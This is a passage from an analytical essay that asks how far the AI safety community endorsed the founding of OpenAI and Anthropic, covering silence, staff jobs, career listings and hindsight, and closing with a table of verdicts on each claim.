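Most people in the field published nothing about either founding, but their silence does not mean they consented. Even people who know about a plan and can easily object may stay silent because they have no view on it or expect an objection to change nothing. A researcher who read about OpenAI in the newspaper had little reason to object, since Musk and Altman had not asked for her opinion.

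People with inside knowledge may be the least free to talk. In a discussion of OpenAI in 2021, a researcher who had left it for DeepMind two years earlier wrote that former insiders with a negative impression felt "both constrained and conflicted" about speaking publicly. He included himself, because he now worked for a competitor. Kiely's own post is a small example of how hard it is to infer people's views from their silence. Three people voted it down to an agreement score of −5, and none had explained why when he asked. They might have thought he blamed the community too much or too little.

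Taking a job at an AI company is also weaker evidence of endorsement than it seems. Safety researchers' reasons for taking these jobs often have nothing to do with whether the company should exist. One defender of such jobs argued that researchers inside a company can keep track of what it is doing, make colleagues take the danger more seriously by eating lunch with them, and leave a paper trail or blow the whistle if something goes wrong. Someone who wished that Anthropic had never been founded could accept all of these reasons. Researchers may also be motivated by pay. The day after OpenAI launched, it raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each because DeepMind was trying to hire them away.

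Some employees do endorse their company. One who joined Anthropic in 2021 wrote in reply to the critical essay that he had thought the company was "an extraordinarily good way to help make AI go well for humanity" and still did. Before joining, he had written down what would make him quit. This is a clear endorsement by one person. It is unsurprising given his job, but the evidence for it is his statement.

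The same caution applies to job recommendations. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, listed positions at both companies on a page of jobs meant to help with the world's most pressing problems. Critics complained that this promoted the companies, and that some of the jobs, such as supporting OpenAI's office computers, had little to do with safety. A reader of the 2025 essay replied that the Anthropic listings were limited to roles at least vaguely related to safety. Listing jobs on that basis recommends the work without endorsing the founding of the company, although an applicant could understandably think it endorses both.

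### Hindsight

Knowing that OpenAI released ChatGPT and that the race between AI companies sped up affects how people describe what they and others thought beforehand. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", but this isn't evidence of what he said in December 2015. His book with Soares expresses "ambivalence or regret" about the institute's influence on the industry. That doesn't show that they had endorsed OpenAI, because people often regret consequences they never approved of.

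Hindsight also makes old approval look more foolish than it was. Kiely says the praise for OpenAI is the part of *Life 3.0* that has aged worst. In 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit with a humanitarian mission and founders who talked about safety. A fair critic would ask what Tegmark had reason to expect then. He had some reason to worry, since his institute had republished Alexander's warning about a reckless competition, but neither he nor Alexander could have known what OpenAI would look like in 2026.

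Early critics deserve the same treatment. Alexander was right that competition would be a problem. But he mainly criticized open publication, which turned out to matter less because OpenAI became more secretive. It would be too generous to credit him with predicting everything people now dislike about the company.

### What the evidence supports

The table gives separate verdicts on the five things people may mean when they say that the community was behind these companies.

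| Claim | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The community's ideas influenced the founders | Yes, alongside rivalry with Google | Yes, since the founders came from the field |
| Members contributed | Yes, through contacts before the launch and money after it | Yes, as founders, early investors and staff |
| Named members endorsed it | Tegmark, by Kiely's account, and Open Philanthropy, both in 2017 | At least one early employee explicitly; Tallinn invested with reservations |
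| Most members endorsed it | Unknown | Unknown |
| The community did it collectively | No | No |

"Unknown" means that the evidence fits a large majority in favour about as well as a large majority against. We can be more confident that neither founding was a collective action by the field, because we know roughly who set up each company and there is no sign that the rest of the field took part in a wider plan.

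An accurate sentence about OpenAI would be "Arguments from the AI safety community helped inspire OpenAI's founders, and by 2017 some prominent members had welcomed the non-profit, though others criticised its plans from the first week." For Anthropic, it would be "AI safety researchers founded Anthropic with early money from two of the field's main donors, but at least one invited investor refused because he thought it would make AI more dangerous."
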